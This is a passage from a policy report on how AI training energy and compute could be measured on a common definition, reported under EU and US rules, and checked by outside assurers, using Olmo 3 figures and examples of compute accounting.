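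A bill in the US Congress would avoid the question of who rented what by having the data centre report. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026, H.R. 9183, would require an annual report from every facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses equipment for training or running AI and has a capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes the bill, which Representative Don Beyer introduced in June with Barragán's support. Operators would report the "full range of environmental impacts" to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information, and could fine operators that failed to report.

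The bill's 2024 forerunner in the Senate, S. 3732, was much weaker. It would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, design a voluntary reporting system. It had no size threshold, no definition of the data centres it covered and no penalties. Voluntary disclosure fell after 2022, so such a system would probably have attracted the companies with the least to hide. The new bill keeps a role for NIST, which would bring industry, local governments and others together to develop measurement standards.

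The bill's 50-megawatt threshold is a hundred times the EU's, though the two measure slightly different things. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, it corresponds to about 33,000 chips. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month at a site below the reporting threshold. Many frontier training sites are far larger, so the bill would still cover much of the electricity. But both chambers' versions will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, which should help the bill there.

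California Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven bills on data centres in September 2026, according to *Калифорния обязала дата-центры раскрыть энергопотребление и расход воды* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. One of them, AB 1577, introduces monthly reporting of energy consumption. Two others require operators to report water use, but only when they apply for a building permit or business licence. Three direct the state's utilities commission to set separate electricity rates for data centres, and the last removes an automatic exemption from environmental review. The reporting requirements take effect in 2027.

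The new laws should give officials much better information. Researchers at Santa Clara University had found that almost no data centre in the state published reports on its environmental impact, and that local water suppliers refused to share data, citing privacy. Monthly figures are also more useful to grid planners than the yearly totals in a CSRD statement. AB 1577 resembles the half of California's stalled AB 222 that dealt with operators. The other half, which would have made developers publish the energy used for each model, has no equivalent in the new laws.

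### What no rule yet requires

Suppose a developer trains a model on rented computers in Texas during 2026 and sells access to it in Europe. The AI Office can ask for the compute and energy figures but has to keep them secret. The cloud company includes the electricity in its own emissions report to California, without listing the training separately. The developer may leave the electricity out of its report altogether. The EU's database doesn't cover a data centre in Texas, and California's monthly reports won't either. If Congress passed something like H.R. 9183, the public could see a total for the site, provided the site was large enough. Even with every public document from these sources, a researcher couldn't work out how much energy the model took to train.

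None of these rules requires a developer to publish the training energy or compute for a named model, or to have an outsider check either figure. They also don't specify whether to count the experiments and abandoned runs that came before the final training run. The AI Act's duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research and development before then. A developer that trained a large model and used it only for its own research could therefore have no duty to document anything, however much electricity the training used.

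Still, any developer that sells a recent closed model in the EU should already have a compute figure, an energy figure (unless it used the "N/A" option) and a description of how it got them. Publishing these under a new law would cost very little, which weakens the objection that reporting is too expensive, at least for large companies. The objection about trade secrets would remain, and the figures would be comparable only to the extent that developers used similar methods.

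## Can training energy and compute be measured on a common definition?

Developers can measure training energy and compute well enough for a reporting duty, but agreeing on what counts as training is harder. For one recent family of open models, an accurate energy figure could range from 1.4 to 12.3 gigawatt-hours, depending on which work it includes.

### Two ways to count compute

In an annex to its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) describes two methods. One starts from the model. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the approximate formula is:

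C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

The other method starts from the machines:

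C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieves. No training run gets close to 100 percent utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

A developer can use either method, or a different one, as long as it records its assumptions and believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports. With that margin, a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 10.4 × 10^24, which is above the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

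Both formulas are easy to misapply. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion per token, putting the trillion into the formula makes the answer ten times too high. In the hardware method, peak speed depends on numerical precision. Many chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that uses the wrong peak can be off by a factor of two.

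The model-based formula also leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in a long text. A footnote in the guidelines seems to misstate when this work is negligible. It requires the number of parameters to be well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens the model reads at once, which is true of practically every language model. The 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, which the guidelines cite for the formula, instead compares text length with the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). At a width of 10,000, texts of 120,000 tokens would roughly double the compute per token. Developers do most training on much shorter texts, so the omission usually makes little difference.

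The two methods are also less independent than they look. A developer usually calculates utilisation by working out the number of operations from the model and dividing it by the number the chips could have done at peak speed. Someone who knows only the chip-hours has to guess the utilisation, and can guess badly. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives enough detail to test this on Olmo 3, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and its main training stage used about 6 trillion tokens and 1.05 million chip-hours.

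The model-based formula gives about 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 31 percent on these chips. The European Commission assumes 50 percent in its worked examples. At 50 percent, the hardware method gives 1.87 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 62 percent more than the model-based figure and outside the permitted margin.

### Energy from a meter or an estimate

If nobody has metered a training run, a developer can estimate its energy use with another short formula:

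Energy = chip-hours × power per chip × PUE

The power figure should include the chip's share of the power used by the rest of its server, such as the processors, memory and fans. Multiplying by power usage effectiveness (PUE) then adds cooling and the data centre's other overheads.

Metering is an imperfect alternative because a building's meter also records other work, and sensors in the chips miss the rest of the server. Morrison and colleagues read each chip's power at intervals of less than a second. They multiplied the result by 1.74, a factor from the research organisation Epoch AI, to cover other computing equipment, and by a PUE of 1.2 that the data-centre operator supplied. Together these multipliers slightly more than double the reading, so less than half of the final figure comes from direct measurement.

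Earlier work of this kind, including some by the same researchers, left out the factor of 1.74. Without it, their total for Olmo 3 would fall from 12.3 gigawatt-hours to 7.1. A reader comparing an older model with Olmo 3 could easily mistake this change of method for an increase in consumption.

Developers without power readings often estimate power use from the rating on the chip manufacturer's data sheet. Raza and colleagues treat this rating as an upper limit and assume that chips draw 60 to 80 percent of it. The Olmo 3 chips, rated at 700 watts, drew 620 to 649 watts in the main training stage, or about 90 percent. In one part of reinforcement learning, a later stage, they drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three-quarters of the time waiting. Assuming 60 to 80 percent would therefore underestimate power use in the main stage and greatly overestimate it in that part of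 reinforcement learning.

According to Morrison and colleagues, Meta assumed that the chips training its Llama models drew full rated power throughout. This is a cautious assumption for the main stage of training, where it overstates consumption by perhaps a tenth. For the chips that sat waiting while the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained, it would have given a figure 3.3 times too high.

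### One run, three energy figures

Training a hypothetical dense model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters on 10 trillion (10^13) tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 percent of it, the run takes 1.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 4.2 million chip-hours. At 1 kilowatt per chip and a PUE of 1.2, it uses about 5 gigawatt-hours.

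The table keeps the model, the data and the peak speed the same and changes only the other assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Utilisation | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Chip-hours | 3.3 million | 4.2 million | 5.6 million |
| Power per chip | 0.7 kW | 1 kW | 1.4 kW |
| PUE | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Training energy | 2.6 GWh | 5.0 GWh | 10.9 GWh |

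The highest figure is more than four times the lowest for the same compute. The extreme combinations are unlikely, partly because chips that spend more time waiting tend to draw less power, but the range is plausible. Scaling up the main training stage of the larger Olmo 3 model to 6 × 10^24 FLOP gives about 7.4 gigawatt-hours. Raza and colleagues' table lists estimates of GPT-4's training emissions from 4,240 to 18,870 tonnes, which is also a factor of more than four, though some of the difference may come from different assumptions about the electricity grid.

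This is a serious problem for a rule that lets developers infer energy from compute, as the AI Act does when they don't know the energy consumption. A developer that wanted a low number could choose the low assumptions, describe them honestly and report 2.6 gigawatt-hours. A developer could also use the value of 0.7 kilowatts by mistake, because it matches the rating of a common chip but leaves out the rest of the server. If the compute estimate could also be off by 30 percent in either direction, the range widens to between 1.8 and 14.2 gigawatt-hours. Developers report energy on the EU's documentation form to two significant figures, which would make any of these numbers look far more precise than it is.

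Developers can easily fix this by recording the missing facts. If they report actual chip-hours, the calculation no longer depends on utilisation, and the ratio of the highest figure to the lowest falls from 4.2 to 2.5. If they also measure the power used by the chips and their servers, only the PUE remains uncertain, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. A rule could still allow estimates, but it should require developers to base them on chip-hours and measured power instead of FLOP.

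### What counts as training compute

A modern model goes through many stages before release, and developers also do a lot of computing that isn't done on the final model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining, the main stage, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, so it was fairly safe to ignore the rest. Developers now rely much more on other methods. Some of these take a lot of compute, which rules often fail to count.

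The AI Act doesn't specify exactly which activities belong to training, but the European Commission's guidelines give a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They also give examples of what developers can leave out.

| Activity | Counts towards a model's cumulative training compute? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and later training of the model itself | Yes |
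| Training an earlier model whose parameters the new one reuses | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training text that a model writes), including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model from which the new one learns by distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
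| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

The guidelines apply this broad count to models with systemic risk, and to deciding whether a model is one. For other models, training compute means only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. Compute figures for the two groups can therefore cover different operations. For example, the figure for a smaller model trained mostly on private synthetic data could exclude the compute used to generate that data.

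The rules for counting an earlier model's compute can treat successors with similar abilities differently. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on one model and 2 × 10^24 on a successor. If the successor starts from the first model's parameters, its cumulative compute is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. If the successor is instead distilled, meaning it learns to imitate the first model's answers, its compute is 2 × 10^24 FLOP plus the compute used to generate any private training data. It stays far below the threshold, though it may have gained much of the same ability.

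Each exclusion is defensible if the purpose is to predict what a model can do. A failed experiment teaches the researchers something but doesn't change the model. It still uses electricity, though, so the boundary for compute is a poor boundary for energy. Even within a single run, the guidelines exclude calculations that chips repeat to save memory, while a meter includes the electricity used for them. If a law said "report the energy for the training compute above", developers could not measure that energy with a meter.

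### Stage-by-stage figures for Olmo 3

Morrison and colleagues give the first detailed breakdown of the energy used across all these stages. Olmo 3 has two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out long chains of reasoning first. The table shows the chip-hours for the whole family and the share of each stage's chip-hours used for development, which includes experiments, trials of settings and failed runs.

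| Stage | What happens | Chip-hours | Share spent on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict text from a huge body of data | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | It trains further on smaller, selected data, including long texts | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | It learns from example answers | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | It learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
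| Reinforcement learning | It attempts tasks with checkable answers and learns from the results | 1.41 million | 91.8% |
| Total | | 8.34 million | 82.2% |

Morrison and others put development at about half in an earlier study of models with a simpler training process. They attribute the increase to the number of stages, each of which has its own settings and data to try out.

The share seems similar at much larger developers, although a non-profit research laboratory might experiment more than a company. Morrison and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Denain and Wu for Epoch AI, which used financial disclosures to estimate that final training runs made up only 10 to 23 percent of research computing spending at three major AI companies. The comparison is rough because that analysis measures spending rather than chip-hours.

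Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the difference in energy use between the Think and Instruct models. After the shared stages, the larger Think model used 98 megawatt-hours, 17 times as much as its Instruct counterpart. Generating practice answers took 87 percent of that energy, because the answers averaged over 10,000 tokens and the model had to produce them repeatedly. Still, the 98 megawatt-hours were only about 7 percent of what the same model used in pretraining. For Olmo 3, leaving out reinforcement learning would distort the total much less than leaving out the experiments. This could be quite different for a developer that does much more reinforcement learning.

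The next table shows four totals, derived from the published figures, that a developer could defend as "the training energy of Olmo 3". The last two use emissions figures, converted to energy at the study's factor of 0.332 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

| What the total includes | Energy |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter model | 1.4 GWh |
| Every final training run for all four models | 1.9 GWh |
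| The same, plus generating synthetic data | 4.0 GWh |
| The same, plus experiments and failed runs | 12.3 GWh |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of almost nine, twice the gap in the hypothetical run. Better meters would not reduce this difference.

Even this careful study has a boundary problem. The laboratory generated its synthetic data on Frontier, a government supercomputer in Tennessee, and did the rest of the work in Texas. The published emissions for the data match the result of applying the Texas site's PUE and grid factor to Frontier. The effect on the total is probably modest, but a standard would need to require each site's own factors.

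It is also difficult to give a figure for each model in a family. The Think and Instruct versions of each size share nearly all their training. If the laboratory reported the full training energy of each of the four models, the figures would add up to 3.8 gigawatt-hours, although the final runs used only 1.9. If it assigned the shared energy to one version of each size, the other would appear to have used almost no energy. The 8.3 gigawatt-hours used in development are even harder to divide, because some experiments served all four models and some will help with future models.

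Morrison and colleagues spread the emissions from making the chips over a four-year life and get 172 tonnes, about 4 percent of the project's known total of 4,251 tonnes. They call the estimate rough because chip makers don't publish the data. Manufacturing emissions should be counted in a carbon footprint but left out of a figure for training energy.

### What Mistral and Google disclosed

Two companies published unusually detailed environmental figures in 2025. Neither disclosure lets a reader work out how much electricity a model took to train.

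In July, Mistral released a life-cycle assessment of its model Large 2, prepared with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME. Mistral put the emissions from training the model and running it for 18 months at 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and water consumption at 281,000 cubic metres. The assessment had a wide boundary that included manufacturing the servers. But Mistral published no figure in megawatt-hours and didn't separate training from use. A rival that published only its training emissions would look better simply because it had counted fewer sources.

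Google's figures, from August, cover use but not training. Google reported that the median text request to its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours. This includes the AI chips, the processors and memory that serve them, idle machines kept ready, and data-centre overheads, but excludes the network outside the data centre and the user's own device. Google also calculated that counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Anyone designing a standard can use these two figures to see how far results differ when one company counts whole systems and another counts chips. But readers can learn little about the heaviest requests from a median, and Google didn't publish the number of requests, so nobody can calculate a total.

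More than a year later, Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported that no AI company had published how the energy use of its models compares. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, therefore made its own estimates for models in use. It estimated that the larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI took nearly four times as much energy on average as the smaller ones. Its chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, who also worked on *Misinformation by Omission*, hopes that developers who disagree will respond with real data.

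### The Commission's work on a method

The European Commission could settle much of this without reopening the AI Act, because it has the power to set a method for measuring both compute and energy through a delegated act. A delegated act is secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

So far the Commission has paid for a study and held a consultation. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reported on 10 April that responses were due by 15 May. The consultation was addressed to companies that develop or deploy AI, from start-ups to large enterprises, and to their suppliers of components and services, according to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*. Including suppliers makes sense because a developer that rents its computers depends on suppliers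 for power readings and PUE. The questionnaire was anonymous, and the AI Office is to publish only a summary of the combined results.

The questions covered both training and use. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission considers data on computational resources, electricity consumption and hardware details necessary. Replacing the assumptions in the hypothetical run with facts would require roughly the same data. The Commission also asked whether companies can obtain the data and which indicators of AI performance would be suitable.

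Performance is relevant because the Commission is considering an energy and emissions label. A refrigerator label can relate electricity use to the volume cooled. An AI label would need a similar denominator, and developers could argue for years over whether to use tokens, completed tasks or test scores. A reporting duty needs only the energy figure, so tying the measurement method to the label could delay reporting, which is the simpler task.

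The Commission has also faced pressure over gaps in the current rules. A Member of the European Parliament complained that the code of practice appears to sometimes excuse developers from the AI Act's energy duty. The Commission answered that it could only judge the code as a whole (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions but can only recommend changes. She opened an inquiry and closed it in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

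A common definition could also come from the technical standards that the Commission has requested. Arcep (2025), the French communications regulator, suggests that these standards could include a common framework for measuring AI's environmental impact.

### How greenhouse-gas accounting settles boundaries

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, from which the ESRS take their three scopes, addresses a similar problem for companies. Its corporate standard sets a company's reporting boundary mainly by ownership or control, and the company has to apply the approach it chooses throughout. The scopes are meant to stop two companies from both counting the same electricity as their own direct or purchased energy. If a later change in a company's structure or method makes a significant difference, the company recalculates the base year against which it measures progress.

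Some of this would transfer easily to AI. Developers could report stages separately, as companies do with scopes, so that readers can compare the same stages. They could also recalculate old figures when a method changes. With such a rule, readers would not have to guess whether the 1.74 multiplier explains a difference between an old model and a new one.

Control is much less useful for deciding what counts as training. An accountant can use it to establish whose electricity was used, usually from a contract or a property register, but deciding whether a job belonged to a model's training requires knowing the job's purpose. Two jobs run on the same chips in the same week can produce identical meter readings, even if one is the final run and the other is an experiment that the developer later drops.

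The Protocol's separate standard for products comes closer, because a model is more like a product than a company. It requires a company to count the processes in the product's life cycle, including making it, and to divide shared processes by a stated rule. It treats research and development as a corporate activity that companies don't have to include. This matters little for a washing machine, since making and running the machines uses far more energy than designing them, but for Olmo 3 it would leave out about two-thirds of the energy.

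Company and model accounts also differ in how they count emissions from making chips. Under the Protocol's Scope 3 rules, a company counts all of these emissions in the year it buys the chips. Morrison and colleagues spread them over the chips' working life, which is the only sensible approach for a single model. A developer could follow both methods correctly and publish a company footprint with no obvious relation to its models' footprints.

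Bahi and colleagues try to connect the two systems by dividing AI's life cycle into seven phases, from making the hardware to disposing of it, and assigning each a main emissions scope. This helps clarify who reports what, but it doesn't define where one phase ends and the next begins, and most of the differences in training figures arise at those boundaries.

### What a common standard would have to fix

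Dropping the single total would improve reporting most. A developer could report the energy of each model's final runs, with separate lines for pretraining, later training and private synthetic data, and report development energy once a year for the whole company. It would then not have to assign each experiment to a model, and the yearly figure would include large models that it trains but never sells. Morrison and colleagues would accept, as a minimum, development energy stated as a multiple of the final run's energy, though their own accounts show that a laboratory can do considerably better.

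When several models share a base model, reporting rules should prevent its training energy from being counted more than once. The simplest approach is for developers to report the base model's energy once and, for each later version, name the base model and report only the extra energy. In the same entry, they could name any larger model the new one was distilled from. If the developer never released that larger model, its energy should still be reported, either under its own name or in the yearly development figure.

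The standard would also have to specify which equipment to measure and when measurement starts and stops. A sensible boundary is everything the data centre powers for the run, including servers, networking and cooling. The PUE should be the actual value for that site in those months, because a yearly average hides the extra cooling needed in a hot summer. Measurement should run from when the developer reserves the chips for a job until it releases them. Otherwise, the count could leave out the chips that sat idle for three-quarters of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

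The standard could set deliberately high default values for missing data. In the hypothetical run, a developer with no power readings would have to assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip and a PUE of 1.4. With 4.2 million chip-hours, it would report 8.2 gigawatt-hours instead of 5. A developer that wants to report a lower figure can ask its cloud supplier for readings, which the supplier has a commercial reason to provide. Under the present EU form, a developer that lacks critical data can write "N/A", so it has little reason to ask.

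The definition of compute needs fewer changes, because the Commission's guidelines already provide most of it. Applying the broad count to every model would remove the jump at the threshold. Developers could also report chip-hours, numerical precision and utilisation next to the total to show how they calculated it.

Reporting would still require some judgement. A developer that wanted its model to look efficient could classify the first weeks of a long run as an experiment and count them in the development figure. Because the report would include both figures, lowering one this way would raise the other.

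## Could an outside assurer detect a wrong figure?

With the right records, an outside assurer could find most mistakes in the figures for a training run. Training that the developer left out is much harder to find, because the records of the reported run may contain no trace of it. To find it, the assurer would have to account for all the computing the developer used, which limited assurance normally doesn't involve.

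Suppose a developer trains a model on 8,000 chips for 521 hours, or about 4.2 million chip-hours. The true figures are 6 × 10^24 FLOP and 5 gigawatt-hours, as in the middle case of the earlier example.

### One run under limited and reasonable assurance

Under limited assurance, the assurer would ask the engineers how they calculated the two figures, redo the arithmetic, and compare the energy per operation with that of the developer's earlier models. The comparison would catch a misplaced decimal point. If the developer reported 0.5 gigawatt-hours, the run would look ten times as efficient as the previous run, and the assurer would ask why.

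An assurer is less likely to catch a mistake that the developer makes every time. If the developer forgets the rest of the server and assumes 0.7 kilowatts per chip instead of 1, it reports 3.5 gigawatt-hours instead of 5. If it made the same mistake for its earlier models, the new figure will look normal compared with theirs.

Under reasonable assurance, the assurer would also trace the inputs to their sources. The job log gives the number of chips and the start and stop times. Power readings from a sample of servers would show about 1 kilowatt per chip, and the building's meters would give the PUE. As a separate check, the assurer could recalculate the compute from the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes when stored at two bytes per parameter, so the developer would find it hard to claim the model was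 half that size, and the training log records how many tokens it processed. The assurer would also test the developer's controls, such as whether an engineer can relabel or delete a job after it finishes.

These procedures are borrowed from the assurance of corporate energy data. Kamp-Roelands explains that the report on a limited assurance engagement must summarize the procedures performed. A reader could therefore at least find out whether the assurer had inspected a meter.

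### Who holds the records

A developer that owns its data centre holds nearly all the records an assurer would want, but if it rents, the cloud company holds many of them.

| Record | What an assurer can learn from it | Who usually holds it when the developer rents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long | The developer | The developer chooses the labels |
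| Allocation logs | Which machines each customer had, and when | The cloud company | They don't show what the customer did |
| Invoices | How much computing the developer bought | Both | A flat fee for reserved capacity may not list hours |
| Chip inventory | The number and type of chips in the building | The cloud company | Some chips may be idle or broken |
| Electricity meters | Energy used by the building or part of it | The cloud company or its landlord | One meter may cover several customers |

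An assurer hired by the developer has no automatic right to the cloud company's records. The cloud company might refuse access to protect its other customers, since the meter for a shared building includes their electricity too. Without those records, the assurer could still check the compute figure fairly well, but the energy figure would depend on what the cloud company had told the developer.

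In financial auditing, when many companies outsource their payroll to one provider, an auditor examines the provider's controls and writes a report that all the customers' auditors can use. The international standard ISAE 3402 covers these reports. A cloud company could commission such a report on its chip-hour records and meters instead of receiving a visit from each developer's assurer. A law could require this, or developers could insist on it in their contracts.

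*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes something similar to check whether restricted customers are getting too much computing from American cloud companies. The cloud company would gather its allocation logs and billing or usage records for each customer and calculate the total FLOP with the hardware-based formula. It would report the total twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, or to accredited auditors.

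Utilisation is the weak point in that calculation. A common utilisation reading gives the share of time the chip was doing anything, so it can be close to 100 percent while the chip achieves only 40 percent of its peak arithmetic speed. A cloud company that used this reading would put the example run at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the true figure. The cloud company's chip-hours are therefore better evidence for an assurer than its FLOP figure.

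### Checking that nothing is missing

Recalculation tests only the figures the developer has reported. Suppose the developer trained the model further with reinforcement learning and logged that work under another project. The chip-hours, power and PUE for the reported run would all be correct, and an assurer could trace each to accurate records without learning that the later stage existed.

To find the missing stage, the assurer has to start with all the chip-hours available to the developer and account for how they were used. The total must equal the chip-hours used by all jobs plus idle time. The table shows a hypothetical year.

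| | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Bought from cloud company A | 30.0 |
| Bought from cloud company B | 12.0 |
| Available on the developer's own chips | 8.0 |
| Total available | 50.0 |
| The reported run | 4.2 |
| Later training that the developer reported | 1.1 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 14.0 |
| Running models for customers | 24.0 |
| Idle time and repairs | 2.2 |
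| Total accounted for | 47.0 |
| Unexplained | 3.0 |

The unexplained hours are 6 percent of the total but equal to 71 percent of the hours reported for the run. At 1.2 kilowatt-hours each, including cooling, they used 3.6 gigawatt-hours. If an assurer ignored gaps below 5 percent of the total, the developer could leave out up to 2.5 million chip-hours. A company ten times as large could leave out several runs of this size.

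The assurer can avoid this problem by doing the calculation separately for each cluster of chips and each week. A cluster of 8,000 chips provides about 1.3 million chip-hours a week, and 5 percent of that is 67,000, or less than 2 percent of the reported run.

Researchers who study how to verify international AI agreements call this method compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could show that its other work accounted for the full capacity of its data centres, and so prove that it had not trained a model above some threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that produce a certificate for each workload. If the verifier separately knows the total compute, the developer can account for all of it only by handing over every certificate. An assurer could do a simpler version today with ordinary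 logs and invoices, although a dishonest developer can falsify a log more easily than a certificate from a secure chip.

The check works better in chip-hours than in FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a run declared at 10^25 FLOP may have involved 1.5 × 10^25, because chips repeat some calculations to save memory. If the assurer did the check in FLOP, an honest developer would appear to have hidden a third of its computing.

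The chip-hours can add up correctly even if some are mislabelled. The developer could add the missing 3 million chip-hours to the line for customers, which would bring it to 27 million and close the gap. During reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating answers, which can look a lot like serving customers. The assurer therefore has to sample that line too. If the assurer picks 25 chip-hours from it at random and traces each back to its job, the chance of hitting the hidden training at least once is about 95 percent, but someone still has to recognise it as training.

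The total may also be incomplete. An assurer can look for unlisted cloud companies in the developer's payment records, but free computing, such as time granted on a government supercomputer, does not appear there. An assurer would therefore have to ask about grants and partnerships as well as purchases.

Reasonable assurance would normally include such a completeness check. Under limited assurance, the assurer would probably do it only if something else looked wrong. A law could make the check compulsory for limited assurance. That might cost much less than reasonable assurance of everything, though nobody has published a price for either.

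An assurer can check completeness only within the reporting boundary. If a law requires developers to report only the energy used for pretraining, even a positive opinion wouldn't cover the energy used for reinforcement learning.

### How the EU verifies emissions for its carbon market

The EU already requires reasonable assurance for one physical quantity, the carbon dioxide emissions reported under its Emissions Trading System. Power stations, factories and airlines in the system must give up one allowance for every tonne they emit, and an independent verifier checks each operator's emissions report every year.

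The European Commission's Accreditation and Verification Regulation of 2018 sets the threshold for a material error at 5 percent of total emissions for installations that emit up to 500,000 tonnes a year, and at 2 percent for larger ones. The verifier can also treat a smaller error as material if it could affect the authority's decisions. Under the CSRD, by contrast, the assurer has to judge what size of error in an energy figure would matter to readers.

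A 5 percent threshold for the example run would be 0.25 gigawatt-hours. The mistake over power per chip amounts to 1.5 gigawatt-hours, six times the threshold. Leaving out a reinforcement learning stage would also exceed the threshold if that stage used about 7 percent as much energy as pretraining, as it did for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model.

The same threshold would not work for compute under the current EU rules, because the European Commission accepts an error margin of 30 percent. A figure that is 20 percent too low can comply with the guidelines, so an assurer would have no basis for calling it wrong. The Commission would need to narrow the margin before stricter assurance could help much.

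Emissions verifiers also have the advantage of a monitoring plan, which a national authority approves before the operator starts to monitor its emissions. The plan lists the sources, the meters and the method of calculation. The verifier compares the report with the plan and normally visits the site. If the operator doesn't submit a satisfactory verified report, the authority makes a conservative estimate of the emissions, and the operator has to surrender allowances for that amount.

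An AI developer could file a similar plan before a large run, listing the clusters it would use, the meters and the labels for each stage. This would make it harder to reclassify the first weeks of the run as an experiment once their energy use was known. But a verifier visiting a data centre would learn almost nothing about what the chips were doing, whereas the kilns at a cement works are visible. The trading system is good evidence that verifiers can apply numerical thresholds to metered quantities, but much weaker evidence that they could find a training job that the developer had left out.

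### Who could assure the figures?

Audit firms have the most experience of assurance. The Dutch government preferred to leave CSRD assurance to accountants because they already had quality and ethics systems that other assurers could not build quickly, according to Kamp-Roelands. It has since been exploring whether to allow other assurers too. The accountants' systems would be just as useful for AI figures. An auditor can reconcile invoices with job logs, but may not be able to tell whether a job labelled "evaluation" was training.

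Engineering verifiers, including those accredited for emissions trading, know how to test meters and find gaps in energy data, so they would be a good choice to check the electricity figure. But they have little reason to know how to recognize reinforcement learning in a log.

AI evaluators are the people most likely to recognise a mislabelled job. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has had unusually deep access to one developer since October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work at Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions of information in predefined sensitive categories, and it decides what falls into them.

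Compute figures could easily fall under those terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of what the company can't publish because it is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show such information to evaluators and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. An evaluator with this access might be well placed to check training figures, but Anthropic could stop it from publishing them.

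METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how the terms work in practice, although it assessed how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research, not energy or compute reporting. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to say this and to describe which conclusions depended on redacted material.

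Redaction on that scale would be less of a problem in an assurance report. Auditors don't publish their working papers, and instead of the job logs, readers would need only the energy figure, the method and the assurer's conclusion. If a law made those three things public, developers could keep the rest confidential. The law would also have to stop developers from deciding what counts as sensitive, at least for the required figures.

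Critics doubt that METR is independent enough even for its present role. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Personal ties would matter less for recalculating chip-hours than for judging whether a model is safe, because another assurer could repeat the calculation. They could still matter when an assurer has to decide whether an ambiguous computing job was training.

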